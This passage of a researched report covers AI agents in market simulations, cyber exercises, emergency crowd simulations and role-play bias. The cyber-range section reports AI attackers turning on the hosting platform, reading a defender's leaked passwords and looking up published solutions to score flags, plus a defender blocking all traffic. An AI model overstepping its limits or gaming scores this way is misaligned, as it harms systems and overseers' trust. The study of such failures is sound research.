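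A second market in *Agent Bazaar* tests buyers. Twelve sellers offer used cars to 12 AI buyers over 50 rounds, but a single AI player secretly controls several of the sellers and describes poor cars as good ones. When low ratings ruin one of these sellers' reputations, the player replaces that seller with a new one whose reputation starts at 0.8 out of 1. Security researchers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. A language model makes it easy because it can write each seller's listings in a different style.

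The buyers were fairly hard to fool. With three fake sellers, less than 5% of revenue went to the fraudster, and with nine fakes out of 12 sellers, 10% to 17% did. The fraud did more damage to trade as a whole. Bids fell from about ten per round to six as buyers became wary, and honest sellers lost business too. When half the sellers were fake, instructing Gemini buyers to check each price and reputation against the description cut the fraudster's share by about 30%. Karten and colleagues wrote the fraud into the game, so the experiment measures how well AI buyers cope with fraud, not whether an AI seller would think of it.

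### How one trader's mistake reaches the others

In most markets, traders can affect one another through prices alone. If one trader sells by mistake, the price falls, and another trader who sees only the price may decide to sell too. Wang and Saxena measured how strong this effect could be among AI traders.

Three models first responded to a series of situations in which each held 300 shares. Some included an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation for its accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of those cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. Nearly every sale covered the whole holding. Without a headline, the models differed more. Luna never traded on price movements alone, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of the cases where the price had just dropped 6% and its shares were already losing money.

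Wang and Saxena then built a simulated stock market with hundreds of trading programs that made each choice with the same probability as the models did. They used programs because calling a model for every decision would have been slow. In a smaller check with 200 traders, they called Luna for every decision, and the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the programs.

The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 AI traders in the market, the price fell by almost 10% before recovering. These traders held 120,000 shares in total, and they all sold within four minutes, faster than other investors could buy. A single large seller could sell the same number of shares over ten minutes and lower the price by only 2.6%. When Wang and Saxena gave the traders decision cycles of different lengths, from one to ten minutes, 400 traders caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but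 600 still caused one in 97%.

Price falls could also spread without a headline. When an outside seller caused a fall of 9.2%, 400 traders based on DeepSeek deepened it to 17.3%. Traders based on Luna did not deepen it, because they did not react to prices. With a mixture of all three models the fall was 12.8%, so mixing models made this market more stable, unlike the forecasting market.

No attacker controlled a trader in any of these runs, so the experiment does not directly measure how far one compromised trader's errors would spread, but the simulation's settings allow a rough estimate. Selling 300 shares at once lowers the price of a $100 share by about 12 cents, far less than the falls that led DeepSeek to sell, so one small compromised account would probably do little harm on its own. To do more harm, an attacker would need a very large account, many compromised accounts or, more simply,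 a false headline that every trader reads.

People fall for false headlines too. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything when Wang and Saxena showed them a version of it. However, real hoaxes can be misleading tests. Wang and Saxena also showed Gemini a famous false tweet from 2013, which said that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold only 28% of the time, often because it recognised the hoax. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time.

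The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not stop the crashes caused by the fake headline. It never began in 300 runs. The pause compares the current price with the average over the previous five minutes, and the AI traders' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. A rule that froze the traders' orders after a sharp fall, without waiting for a model to respond, limited the drop to about 1%. Giving each trader an automatic order to sell after losing 3%, a more familiar safeguard, made the crashes much worse. The first sales triggered others, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

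## What do cyber exercises with AI players show?

A cyber exercise can be a discussion of an attack or a real attack on a practice network, and AI players have taken part in both. A player in a discussion only has to name a sensible step, such as searching the server logs, while an agent on a practice network has to carry it out, and its mistakes have effects that nobody scripted.

### A card game about hackers

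Backdoors & Breaches, a card game for practising incident response, is the closest match to a human tabletop exercise that AI players have tried. An incident captain sets up four hidden attack cards, one for each stage of a break-in: how the attackers got in, how they gained further access, how they control the machines and remove data, and how they keep their foothold. The defenders have ten turns to reveal all four.

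Each turn, the players agree on an investigative procedure, such as reviewing the firewall logs, and roll a 20-sided die. Rolls for four "established" procedures get a bonus of 3, and a total of 11 or more is a success. A success reveals a hidden card only if the procedure can detect that kind of attack. Three failures in a row, or a roll of 1 or 20, trigger an inject, which is an unexpected event such as the lead investigator having a baby and going on leave.

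In *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models*, Liu (2024) had GPT-4o play the captain and five defenders. Centralised teams had a leader, decentralised teams did not, and hybrid teams mixed experts with beginners. Half the teams of each type had only generalists, and the other half included specialists in areas such as network traffic. Each type played 40 games.

| Team | Won | Lost | False alarm | Invalid |
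|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 27 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Decentralised | 25 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Hybrid | 27 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A game was a false alarm if an inject revealed that the "attackers" were testers the company had hired. Invalid games included some that the models ended too early.

Liu attributes the best results to clear leadership and streamlined communication, but every type of team lost exactly four games. Generalists won 41 of 60 games and specialists 38, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. Luck plays a large part in the game. A team that chose a useful procedure every turn, but never one with a bonus, would still lose about 17% of its games to bad rolls. Liu attributes the 12 losses to poor choices, such as favouring procedures with a bonus over ones that suited the attack, but doesn't separate the effect of those choices from bad luck.

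*AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025) then let the players search documents. After a failed attempt, the captain could search either 125 web pages, mostly about security, or 100 invented news stories about break-ins. Eight kinds of team each played 30 games under each condition, winning 65 of 240 games without documents, 105 with the web pages and 129 with the stories. The 2025 game had more attack cards and no injects, so its results are not comparable with those from 2024.

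The ranking of the teams changed too. Teams of generalists with a leader had tied for the most wins in 2024, but without documents they had the fewest. Simulated discussions often lack disagreement, as in the Taiwan Strait game. Liu and Anwar told players on some leaderless teams to challenge one another's proposals, but this did not help them win more often. Those teams won 16 of 60 games without documents, compared with 18 of 60 for leaderless teams without that instruction.

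The improvement with documents is too large to be luck, but it may not reflect better reasoning about attacks. The captain, who knows the hidden cards, writes the search query. One game recreated a break-in at the clothing company The North Face, in which attackers had tried passwords stolen elsewhere, a method called credential stuffing. After a fruitless turn, a search "surfaced evidence of credential stuffing", and the team revealed that card on its next turn. A fairer test would have the defenders write the queries. The players may also have learned the game from the news stories, which a model wrote from the game's own cards. The scoring also needs checking, because one published game log lists a total of 13 as a failure.

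*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) pairs a human player with AI teammates who start by asking questions and give stronger hints if the player is stuck. Four graduate students tried it and said they were more likely to practise with it than with the physical cards, but they had not used the cards during the study, and one of them failed an attention check. All four got full marks on a three-question quiz, but they had not taken it before playing, so the pilot cannot show whether they learned anything.

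### One AI player for a whole group

Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe to simulate HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about incidents involving AI. Players draw a random incident, followed by random injects, and say how they would respond. A small group of people needs 20 minutes or more. In the simulation, a single AI player stood in for the whole group and finished in less than a minute.

In the published example, a company's chess-playing robot broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger. The model, playing the company's management, apologised to the family, offered to support the child's treatment and promised an investigation, with a recall if it found a fault. In the inject that followed, employees were furious because most of them had heard about the accident online or from outsiders. The model promised open forums, press releases and communication training.

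These answers are sensible but contain few decisions. They do not specify whether the robot could keep playing during the investigation, who would lead it or what should happen first. They also do not address whether an immediate apology might cause legal problems, and there was no lawyer at the table to raise this. The first answer included a promise to inform the family, the chess community and the public, but left out the staff. The answer after the inject added the staff without acknowledging the omission, which a human group would probably have discussed in the debrief. A current model would probably give more specific answers than one from 2024, but if it played alone it would still have nobody to disagree with.

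### Attackers and defenders on the same network

A cyber range is a closed practice network of working computers. Most ranges have no defenders, so only the attacker changes anything. AI agents have become very good at attacking such networks. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the UK AI Security Institute had built.

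*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI defender that fixes weaknesses, watches for intruders and responds to them while the AI attacker is at work. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or a smaller one, alias2-mini. Both models acted as themselves rather than playing human roles.

In the simpler tests, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", pieces of data planted on the machines. When there was no defender, it took all 6 flags on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. A defender guarding a single machine made little difference on the larger network, because the attacker could use identical machines nearby. When every machine had its own defender, or one defender controlled them all, the attacker collected no flags.

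The perfect score counted only flags, so a defender could have earned it by disconnecting every server. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would have locked out legitimate users too. The operations manager in the port exercise would have objected to that loss of service. An earlier contest between AI agents, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), did require defenders to keep their services available.

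Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two professional training exercises, one set in a company and the other in a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender got a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
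| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare and government | None | 16 | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the Opus defender tripled the time the attacker needed on the company network and reduced the number of machines it took by 45%. But there was only one run with each defender, and another session without a defender also ended with 6 machines taken, after some workstations crashed. In the defended run, the attacker obtained the password data for the whole network after about four and a half hours, so the defence had failed at its main task with most of the twelve hours left.

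The drop from 16 captured machines to none is also less impressive than it looks. The attacker had far more time when nobody was defending, and in its first session without a defender, which lasted about four hours, it captured only 3 machines. In the run with alias2-mini, the defender put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls, and security measures already built into the network stopped the attacker.

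The runs are more useful for showing how a defence can fail. On the company network, the Opus defender changed the users' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the changes. The attacker logged in to that system and read the new passwords. This could not happen on a range without a defender, because the defender's work created the leak. Someone who tested the defender alone might have counted the password changes as a success.

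### Skill, coordination and unintended actions

The card games are a weak test of an agent's skill because a die roll replaces the technical work. *SecRespond* (2026) tested that work directly by giving 23 models copies of the disks from ten hacked servers, along with the security alerts. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to but often missed intrusions that had triggered no alert. No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any server.

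Exercises with working AI systems also expose weaknesses that few scenario writers would think of. At a 2025 competition, one challenge opened with an animation of fish swimming across the screen. A person could have stopped it with a keystroke, but Claude lost track of what it was doing, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025).

Extra agents have added little in the exercises so far. In the one-hour tests, 30 Opus defenders working separately did no better than one with access to every machine, and they cost $63, compared with $1.31 for the single defender. On another network, a team of attackers captured no more verified flags than a single agent. The alias2-mini defender on the company network launched 66 agents, most of which worked on the wrong things.

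Several agents also did things nobody had intended. When the defences held, attackers turned on the platform hosting the exercise and on the defender's own computer, until the organisers told them these were off limits. One attacker shared a computer with the defender and read the defender's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords. Another looked up published solutions, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could verify only 14 of its 19 flags. The alias2-mini defender on the company network changed its own login settings and locked itself out permanently.

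The lockout was a blunder, but the other incidents are more worrying because the agents made progress by routes the organisers had not thought to forbid. They may not have been disobeying, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added some of the rules only afterwards. Human security testers also work under written limits.

A discussion among people can reveal problems in how they coordinate, as CISA's exercise did when it helped companies and officials work out whom to call. It cannot measure an agent's skill, because the players say what the agent does, and it can include an unintended action only if somebody has already thought of it. In October 2026, about 50 Duke University students advised a mock National Security Council on an AI that had attacked on its own, according to the Sanford School of Public Policy's *Sanford Cyber Cup Students Confront an AI That Attacked on Its Own* (2026).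 The organisers wrote the attack into the scenario, and by then developers had disclosed real cases, including the three breaches covered in Kelley's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

This limit remains when AI players replace the people. In Backdoors & Breaches, the models could choose only from the procedure cards, and no card lets a defender read the captain's notes. The surprises in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* came from agents with working tools on systems that offered more opportunities than the organisers had noticed.

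### Did human teams face the same scenarios?

The card-game simulations, the HAIWIRE simulation and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did not include human teams. Comparisons with people are uncommon in the field. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a review, found them in about 12% of the papers it covered.

Without human players for comparison, it is unclear whether winning two-thirds of the card games is good, or whether the results can guide how to organise a human team. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that AI defenders make the same kinds of oversights as human ones, but they did not test people on the same network. They also can't say whether human attackers would have gone after the hosting platform. The leaked passwords and the lockout are still findings about those AI systems, because the models were playing as themselves.

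Some live competitions include both human and AI teams. At the US national student cyber defence final in April 2026, a team of up to 32 Claude agents competed against ten teams of eight students and finished seventh, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026), an account by one of the attackers, reports that a Claude team at a regional final the month before defended the same systems and received the same injects as the students.

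However, the rankings also depend on the attackers, who did not treat every team alike. In the national final, two attackers concentrated on the Claude team. They relied so heavily on their own AI agents that they sometimes went out for lunch during the attack. Anthropic, Claude's developer, says the attackers went easier on Claude than on the human teams in a 2025 qualifying round, where it came 10th of 28.

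*Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, by Sarjakivi and Moilanen, compared how humans and AI planned rather than how they played. At NATO's Locked Shields exercise in 2025, 17 human teams received the same orders for defending a fictional country. Five AI planners, each tested with three models, then produced plans for the same scenario. The AI planners proposed teams 85% smaller than the human average. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the more successful human teams were also smaller than average, though only by 23%.

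Every planner except the best one made a clearer mistake by inventing systems to defend or leaving some out. The answers also varied so much that Sarjakivi and Moilanen ran each combination three times and analysed only the most complete and coherent plan, which makes the models look better than they typically were. Nobody carried out the AI plans, so the study cannot show whether they would have worked.

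Human and AI attackers are easier to compare, because researchers can give them the same targets. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the AI system ARTEMIS searched a university network for weaknesses and outperformed nine of ten professionals. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested agents on the same new hacking puzzles as human teams, and the best agent's score would have placed it second. But some puzzles that people found hard were not hard for agents, and agents failed some that people solved easily. Exercise organisers therefore cannot assume that AI agents will struggle where human teams do.

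## What do simulated crowds of AI agents add to emergency planning?

Members of the public rarely take part in emergency exercises. Officials decide where to send the police and what to announce, and the facilitator tells them how thousands of people react. Several research teams have now used AI agents to play the crowd.

In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe working with five emergency planners at a university from May 2024 to August 2025: a senior director for disaster recovery and business continuity, a senior director for reputation and issues management, a director for social media, and two specialists in emergency preparedness and response. The planners worked mainly through discussion, usually starting from the previous year's plan, and did not routinely use simulations.

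One planner complained that tabletop exercises involve "a kind of blank human", whom nobody knows anything about and who behaves like everyone else. In meetings with the police, the planners would look at a map and agree to send three officers somewhere, without discussing how long the officers would take, what everyone else would be doing at the same time or how people would react. A better facilitator could have asked how long the officers would take, but no group around a table can work out where 13,000 people will be after four minutes.

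### Five versions of a crowd

| Version | Agents | What it simulated | How the planners responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students discussing a lockdown announcement online | Doubted that anyone could check it |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium during a graduation ceremony | Listed what was missing, including aisles, disabled access and volunteers |
| 3 | 3,000 | Severe weather at the university's own stadium, with volunteers directing people | Used recordings to train volunteers |
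| 4 | About 13,000 | The same ceremony with families and friends added | Agreed that a routine exit matched their experience |
| 5 | About 13,000 | Different exits, announcements and volunteer positions | Adopted two proposals and sent a third for review |

The planners cared about misinformation, but they saw no way to compare the first version with a real emergency. The social media director pointed out that important conversations may happen in private channels. The persona prompts also partly scripted the agents' confusion by including how prone each student was to misread information. The group switched to the graduation ceremony because it happens every year and the researchers could watch it.

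Mistakes in the later versions were useful because they led the specialists to notice what was missing. One specialist saw all the agents moving at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. The other pointed out that the simulation contained only students, although each graduate might bring at least two relatives. The real ceremony in May 2025, which the researchers watched with the planners, confirmed how much guests mattered. More than half of the people there were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as graduates went to find them.

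The planners had not mentioned families in the early discussions, and the researchers could not simulate what nobody had told them about. The same was true of the missing contractor in the port exercise. But the researchers showed their work to people who could tell them what they had left out.

In the final version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose a destination for each agent and wrote the agent's messages to relatives or friends. Fixed rules then moved the agent through the stadium and slowed it in dense crowds.

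### What the planners decided

The simulation first influenced volunteer training. In the third version, the senior director for disaster recovery saw people colliding inside the stadium, well before they reached the exits, because students had chosen exits far from them. This helped the planners work out where volunteers should stand, and they added recordings of the simulation to the training for the 2025 ceremony.

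In August 2025, Li and colleagues compared plans for evacuating the stadium by how long 80% of the agents took to leave. In severe weather, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut that time by 23%. Moving the volunteers made little difference. One planner suggested another exit behind the stage, but it helped less than the northwest one, so the team dropped the idea.

The northwest exit went to a formal feasibility review. The planners adopted the other two proposals, which were to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. They could not carry out every change themselves, because the local police take charge after a bomb threat or a shooting.

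The result about the exit depends mostly on the stadium's layout and the rules for walking through a crowd. A conventional crowd model without a language model might have produced the same result, but the researchers did not run one for comparison. The result about volunteers is weaker because the program gave an agent heading for one exit a 50% chance of reconsidering when it met a volunteer recommending another. If real people follow volunteers much more often than that, moving the volunteers could matter a great deal.

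### WhatIf: planners at the controls

In that study, the planners mostly watched recordings and compared results that the researchers had prepared. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that planners can operate themselves, with 12,278 agents at the same kind of ceremony. Users can place police officers, volunteers, obstacles and threats on a map, open exits and reword announcements. They can also rewind to an earlier moment and try something else, or click on an agent to read its reasons and ask it questions.

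To keep the system fast, the program calls a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, only when an agent's situation changes, such as when the agent hears a new announcement. Rules handle everything else, and most rounds take a second or two.

Five professionals from the same university team tried WhatIf, three of whom had been interviewed for the earlier work. Each followed a guided tornado exercise and then spent 45 minutes alone on an active shooter scenario. In these solo sessions, they ran 14 simulations and made 259 changes. Three of them then worked on the shooter scenario together.

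The planners' most useful discovery was that agents who needed a ramp were crossing the entire stadium during the shooting, because only one exit had one. One planner noticed this in the simulation, but the team had not raised it in its earlier tabletop exercises. Anyone can check for ramps by visiting the stadium, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the agents think like people. The planners would need to make that visit, because they also noticed that the simulated stadium lacked some tunnels and some entrances that could serve as emergency exits. A wheelchair user at the tabletop exercises might have quickly pointed out the ramp problem, without a simulation of 12,278 agents.

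Another planner watched agents ignore his announcement and keep walking towards an exit near a fire. He was frustrated at first, then realised he had assumed he knew where people would go. Noticing that assumption was useful however a real crowd would have behaved, but the agents' behaviour isn't evidence that real people would ignore the announcement.

The planners also noticed agents behaving implausibly. During the shooting, agents gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. A planner questioned some of them and found that they were trying to agree with their companions before moving. Another planner complained that the agents' answers in these interviews were too similar, so the simulation's thousands of agents still had some of the "blank human" problem.

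Li and colleagues did not run a tabletop exercise for comparison, so nobody knows whether the planners would have had the same ideas after spending as long with a map and a good facilitator. The researchers present WhatIf as a way to explore plans and question assumptions, and warn against using it for forecasts.

### What did the researchers check?

The main check against reality was the routine exit from the graduation ceremony. A planner said that the simulated exit matched the 20 minutes people usually take, and the simulation reproduced congestion seen on the stadium's track. However, the researchers had added the families after watching that same ceremony, so predicting the next year's ceremony would have been a fairer test.

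The planners took this match as a reason to trust the simulation in emergencies too, and Li and colleagues recommend starting with familiar events to build such trust. This is a sensible way to catch gross errors, but a routine exit mainly tests the layout, the walking speeds and people's wish to find their families, and cannot show what people would do after a bomb threat. The researchers acknowledge that they never observed behaviour under a real threat or tested whether the new procedures made anyone safer.

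WhatIf's rules combine evidence and guesswork. Li and colleagues used published research to set how fires grow and how crowding affects walking speed. They had no measured frequencies for stampedes, so they chose those settings themselves, and they kept the 50% chance that an agent would reconsider after meeting a volunteer.

When researchers compare models with real residents, the errors can be large. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) used a survey of 946 Florida residents about how they had prepared for Hurricane Milton in 2024 to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could predict people's answers from details such as age, income and housing. On questions about the hurricane, its predictions missed by an average of 1.16 points on a five-point scale. Giving it information drawn from 757 other residents' answers reduced the error only to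 1.07 at best.

Here too, predictions that were accurate on average could be wrong for particular groups. They were consistently too low for people with two or more disadvantages, such as a low income and a disability. In emergency planning, accuracy matters most for these residents because they may need the most help.

### A believable crowd that always obeys

Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town of 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom would stay even if ordered to leave. A planner tests an evacuation order on 10,000 AI players. The simulated residents pack photographs, phone their mothers and all leave. Because everything they say is believable, the planner wrongly concludes that the town needs no rescue crews for people who stay behind.

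The planner also tries three wordings of the order. All three persuade every simulated resident, so she can't use the simulation to choose between them. Checking the simulated town against ordinary rush-hour traffic would not reveal the problem, because that traffic doesn't show how people respond to an evacuation order.

Designers can build in this obedience without meaning to. In the graduation simulation, agents could choose only among exits, other parts of the stadium and meeting places. They could delay, but they could not choose to stay in their seats, and a run normally ended when everyone had left. *GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026, led by a different Li) describes a simulated version of the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima with 196,608 residents. The researchers checked the simulated population against the census, but a census doesn't show who would obey an alarm. In one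 test, all 1,000 agents were at home after an afternoon alarm, because rules limited how they could respond. The researchers warn that this result is not evidence about real evacuations.

Adding personalities does not solve the problem, because the designer then decides how many people disobey. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations*, Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to five increasingly urgent warnings about a fire in their office building. All 100 agents with a neutral personality left, but only 20% of the "extraverted" ones did. This is weak evidence about extraverts, because the prompt also described those workers as negligent, careless and distrustful. The researchers had set one trait high and the other four low for each personality. They link the neutral agents' obedience to the way developers train models to follow instructions.

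Surveys taken after real wildfires provide a better test. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of people who had lived through one of three fires in California and Colorado. Some of them had not been ordered to leave. GPT-4o had to predict who had left, based on their other answers. It correctly identified 82% of those who left but only 31% of those who stayed.

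At those rates, GPT-4o would predict that 2,060 people in the imaginary town would stay, close to the actual 2,000. But only 620 of those 2,060 would really have stayed. The planner would send rescue crews to the empty houses of the other 1,440 and miss 1,380 people who were still at home.

Overall accuracy can hide the same mistake. A conventional statistical model in the study predicted that everyone in one of the fires would leave. It was right 80% of the time because most people had left, but it missed every person who stayed.

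Chen and colleagues then combined language models with a theory of how people judge danger and with examples of the models' past mistakes on the survey data. With Claude 3.5, this system correctly identified 75% of the people who stayed and 94% of those who left. It also worked fairly well when developed on a fire in one state and tested on a fire in the other. So models can learn to predict who will refuse to leave, at least when researchers have records of real refusals.

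### Do any of the results concern AI failures?

The findings about the northwest exit and the ramp concern a stadium and the people who use it. The orderly groups and the similar interview answers are errors in imitating people. These errors would be failures of an AI system only if a similar system were used in real emergencies, such as to tell people on their phones which way to run. An assistant that waited for a whole family to agree during a shooting could get them killed, but none of these studies tested such an assistant.

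One AI system in WhatIf does act as itself: an assistant that turns a planner's typed or spoken request, such as adding a volunteer near the south side, into a change on the map. If it gets a request wrong, the planner could draw conclusions from a scenario she didn't ask for. Users can preview each change before accepting it, but Li and colleagues did not report how often the assistant made such mistakes.

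## What biases do language models bring to the roles they play?

The simulated residents who all obey an evacuation order and the simulated committees that agree at once behave this way partly for the same reasons. A language model picks up habits from its training text and from later tuning on instructions and human feedback, and these habits affect any role an organiser assigns it. Researchers have measured many of them, though often in models that developers have since replaced.

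### The average persona

A language model learns to produce common views and reactions because they appear in its training text far more often than unusual ones. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call the result an "average persona". For example, in a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it guessed other numbers much less often than people did.

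Tuning can narrow the range further. La Cava and Tagarelli found that it reduced the variety of behaviour in several open models, according to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026). *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict people's answers in 20 sets of survey and experimental data. Tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them where people were divided, as they are on most decisions in crisis exercises.

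The best model in SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often. Suppose 80% of a town's residents would evacuate. A prediction of an even split would be off by 30 percentage points, and a score of 40 means cutting that error to roughly 18 points. The model might then predict that 62% will leave or that 98% will. Both predictions get the same score, but a planner who believes the second will expect 2% of residents to stay instead of 20%, and will send far too few rescue crews.

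Researchers often fail to check whether simulated people vary as much as real people do. Of 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared the simulation with human data. All 14 compared the averages, but only nine compared the spread, and most of those nine found less variety in the simulation than among people.

A partial remedy is to use language models only where variety matters less. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the AI industry using models to play institutions such as companies, funders and a regulator, while written rules control the 51 groups of consumers. The simulation can also run on rules alone, which helps show what the models contribute. But when rules control the consumers, the designers have to choose how much the consumers differ, and their choice may be wrong. Taillandier and colleagues warn of "physics washing", in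 which a carefully built environment makes untested assumptions about behaviour look credible.

### Agreement within groups

People tend to like answers that agree with them, so tuning a model on their preferences can teach it to agree. Taillandier and colleagues argue that tuned models therefore suppress realistic conflict and settle into polite consensus. Wu and colleagues mention a simulated social network whose members conformed more than people do.

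In an exercise, this tendency to agree hides the objections that organisers hope to hear. It does not always make the outcome more peaceful, because a group can agree to escalate. In the Taiwan game, longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices.

Telling players to disagree may not be enough, since it did not help Liu and Anwar's leaderless teams win more card games. Taillandier and colleagues propose an index of how far players' views converge, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the variance after a discussion to the variance before it. If the variance in players' ratings of a plan falls from 9 to 0.9, the index is 0.9. Human committees converge too, so the index means little without a human group for comparison.

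They also propose replacing the AI players with simple programs that make the same mix of choices but never interact. If the outcome stays the same, the discussion did not affect it. They have not tried either test.

### Persona prompts that do too little or too much

Even extreme persona prompts, the obvious way to restore variety, made no significant difference in the Taiwan game. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 30 findings about how people handle security and privacy. It compared four kinds of persona, from a bare list of facts such as age and income to a description written for the specific task. Average scores for the four kinds ranged only from 58.7 to 59.5 out of 100.

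The choice of persona still changed some results a lot. On a question about whether people shred or burn personal documents, 461 of 759 simulated people gave the most careful answer when their personas described general attitudes to privacy, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. With personas that described attitudes relevant to the task, 754 gave the most careful answer and only one mentioned lacking the equipment.

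On another test, the task-specific personas did better. People disclose more to a website that links to its privacy policy. Players with general personas gave false details almost every time, with or without the link. With task-specific personas, all 100 gave false details without the link but only 21 did with it, which is close to the effect in people. A detailed persona can therefore help a player notice what matters, but it can also determine the answer. If an organiser describes a port director as "wary of paying criminals", the organiser has largely decided whether she will pay the ransom.

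Taillandier and colleagues cite research in which stronger prompts, meant to force distinctive roles, produced stereotyped and even toxic caricatures. They also hypothesise that personas will fade during long runs as the program keeps summarising earlier events.

The security study also asked players to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk, as theories of human decision-making suggest. This raised the average score by only 2.6 points and slightly lowered scores on questions about attitudes.

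Organisers also cannot rely on AI players to explain why people act as they do. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) tested how well real and simulated reasons predicted whether people would buy a product. Real people's reasons worked best, and simulated ones often made the predictions worse. Interviews with simulated evacuees, like those in WhatIf, may have the same weakness.

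### Wording, order and answer format

A model's answer can depend on details of a question that seem unimportant. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On transcripts from two sets of tests, the model identified at most 5% as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% when asked where the interaction came from. The questions differ slightly in meaning, but an organiser might easily treat them as interchangeable.

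The format of the answer matters too. Hu and colleagues got much better predictions from tuned models when they asked for the percentage of a group that would choose each option than when they read off the probability the model gave to each answer. This is an easy improvement for a survey, but it produces a forecast rather than a player who can respond to events.

Models can also favour an option because of its place in a list. In the port exercise, five of six AI players chose to cut the crane network, which was the first option on their menu. The organisers could shuffle the options between runs to see whether the players preferred the action or its position. Shuffling would not remove the effects of wording, which have no consistent direction that researchers could correct for. People are also sensitive to wording, but Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models may not respond to it in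 the same way.

### Knowing how the crisis ended

A model playing President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis has the outcome in its training data, along with decades of writing about why restraint worked. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, warn that models may reproduce historical events from their training data instead of simulating them. This biases an exercise towards the known ending, so a peaceful run would be poor evidence of how leaders behave when they do not know what will happen.

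Changing names and dates can help, as it did when Wang and Saxena removed Obama's name from the false tweet. But Wu and colleagues point out that a model may still infer the event from the remaining details. A crisis about nuclear missiles on an island near a superpower, for example, would be hard to disguise without turning it into a different crisis.

Organisers can ask the model to identify the event, as Saxena and colleagues did with their market experiment. A correct answer reveals a problem, but hindsight may still influence the choices of a model that answers wrongly. Events from after the end of the training data are safer, but there are few of them, and some become unusable with each new model because its training data ends later.

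### Cultural and political slant

Western and English-language texts are overrepresented in training data. Taillandier and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which tuned models' default opinions were closest to those of liberal, college-educated and secular Americans. Those models are old, but in 2025 Hu and colleagues found that models had particular trouble predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups.

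Language models also tend to leave out more of the variety within groups that appear less often in their training data. An AI player is therefore likely to be a worse substitute for a village elder in Yemen than for an American mayor, and an exercise may underestimate how differently people in other countries would respond.

The simplest remedies for these biases have not worked well. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which role-play did little to remove a liberal slant, and others in which models' moral judgements did not match the values of the people whose language they were using. Data from real people can help, but it reduced the average error only slightly in the Florida hurricane survey.

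### When the model recognises a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A crisis game contains many clues that it is a test, since real users rarely ask a chatbot to command naval forces.

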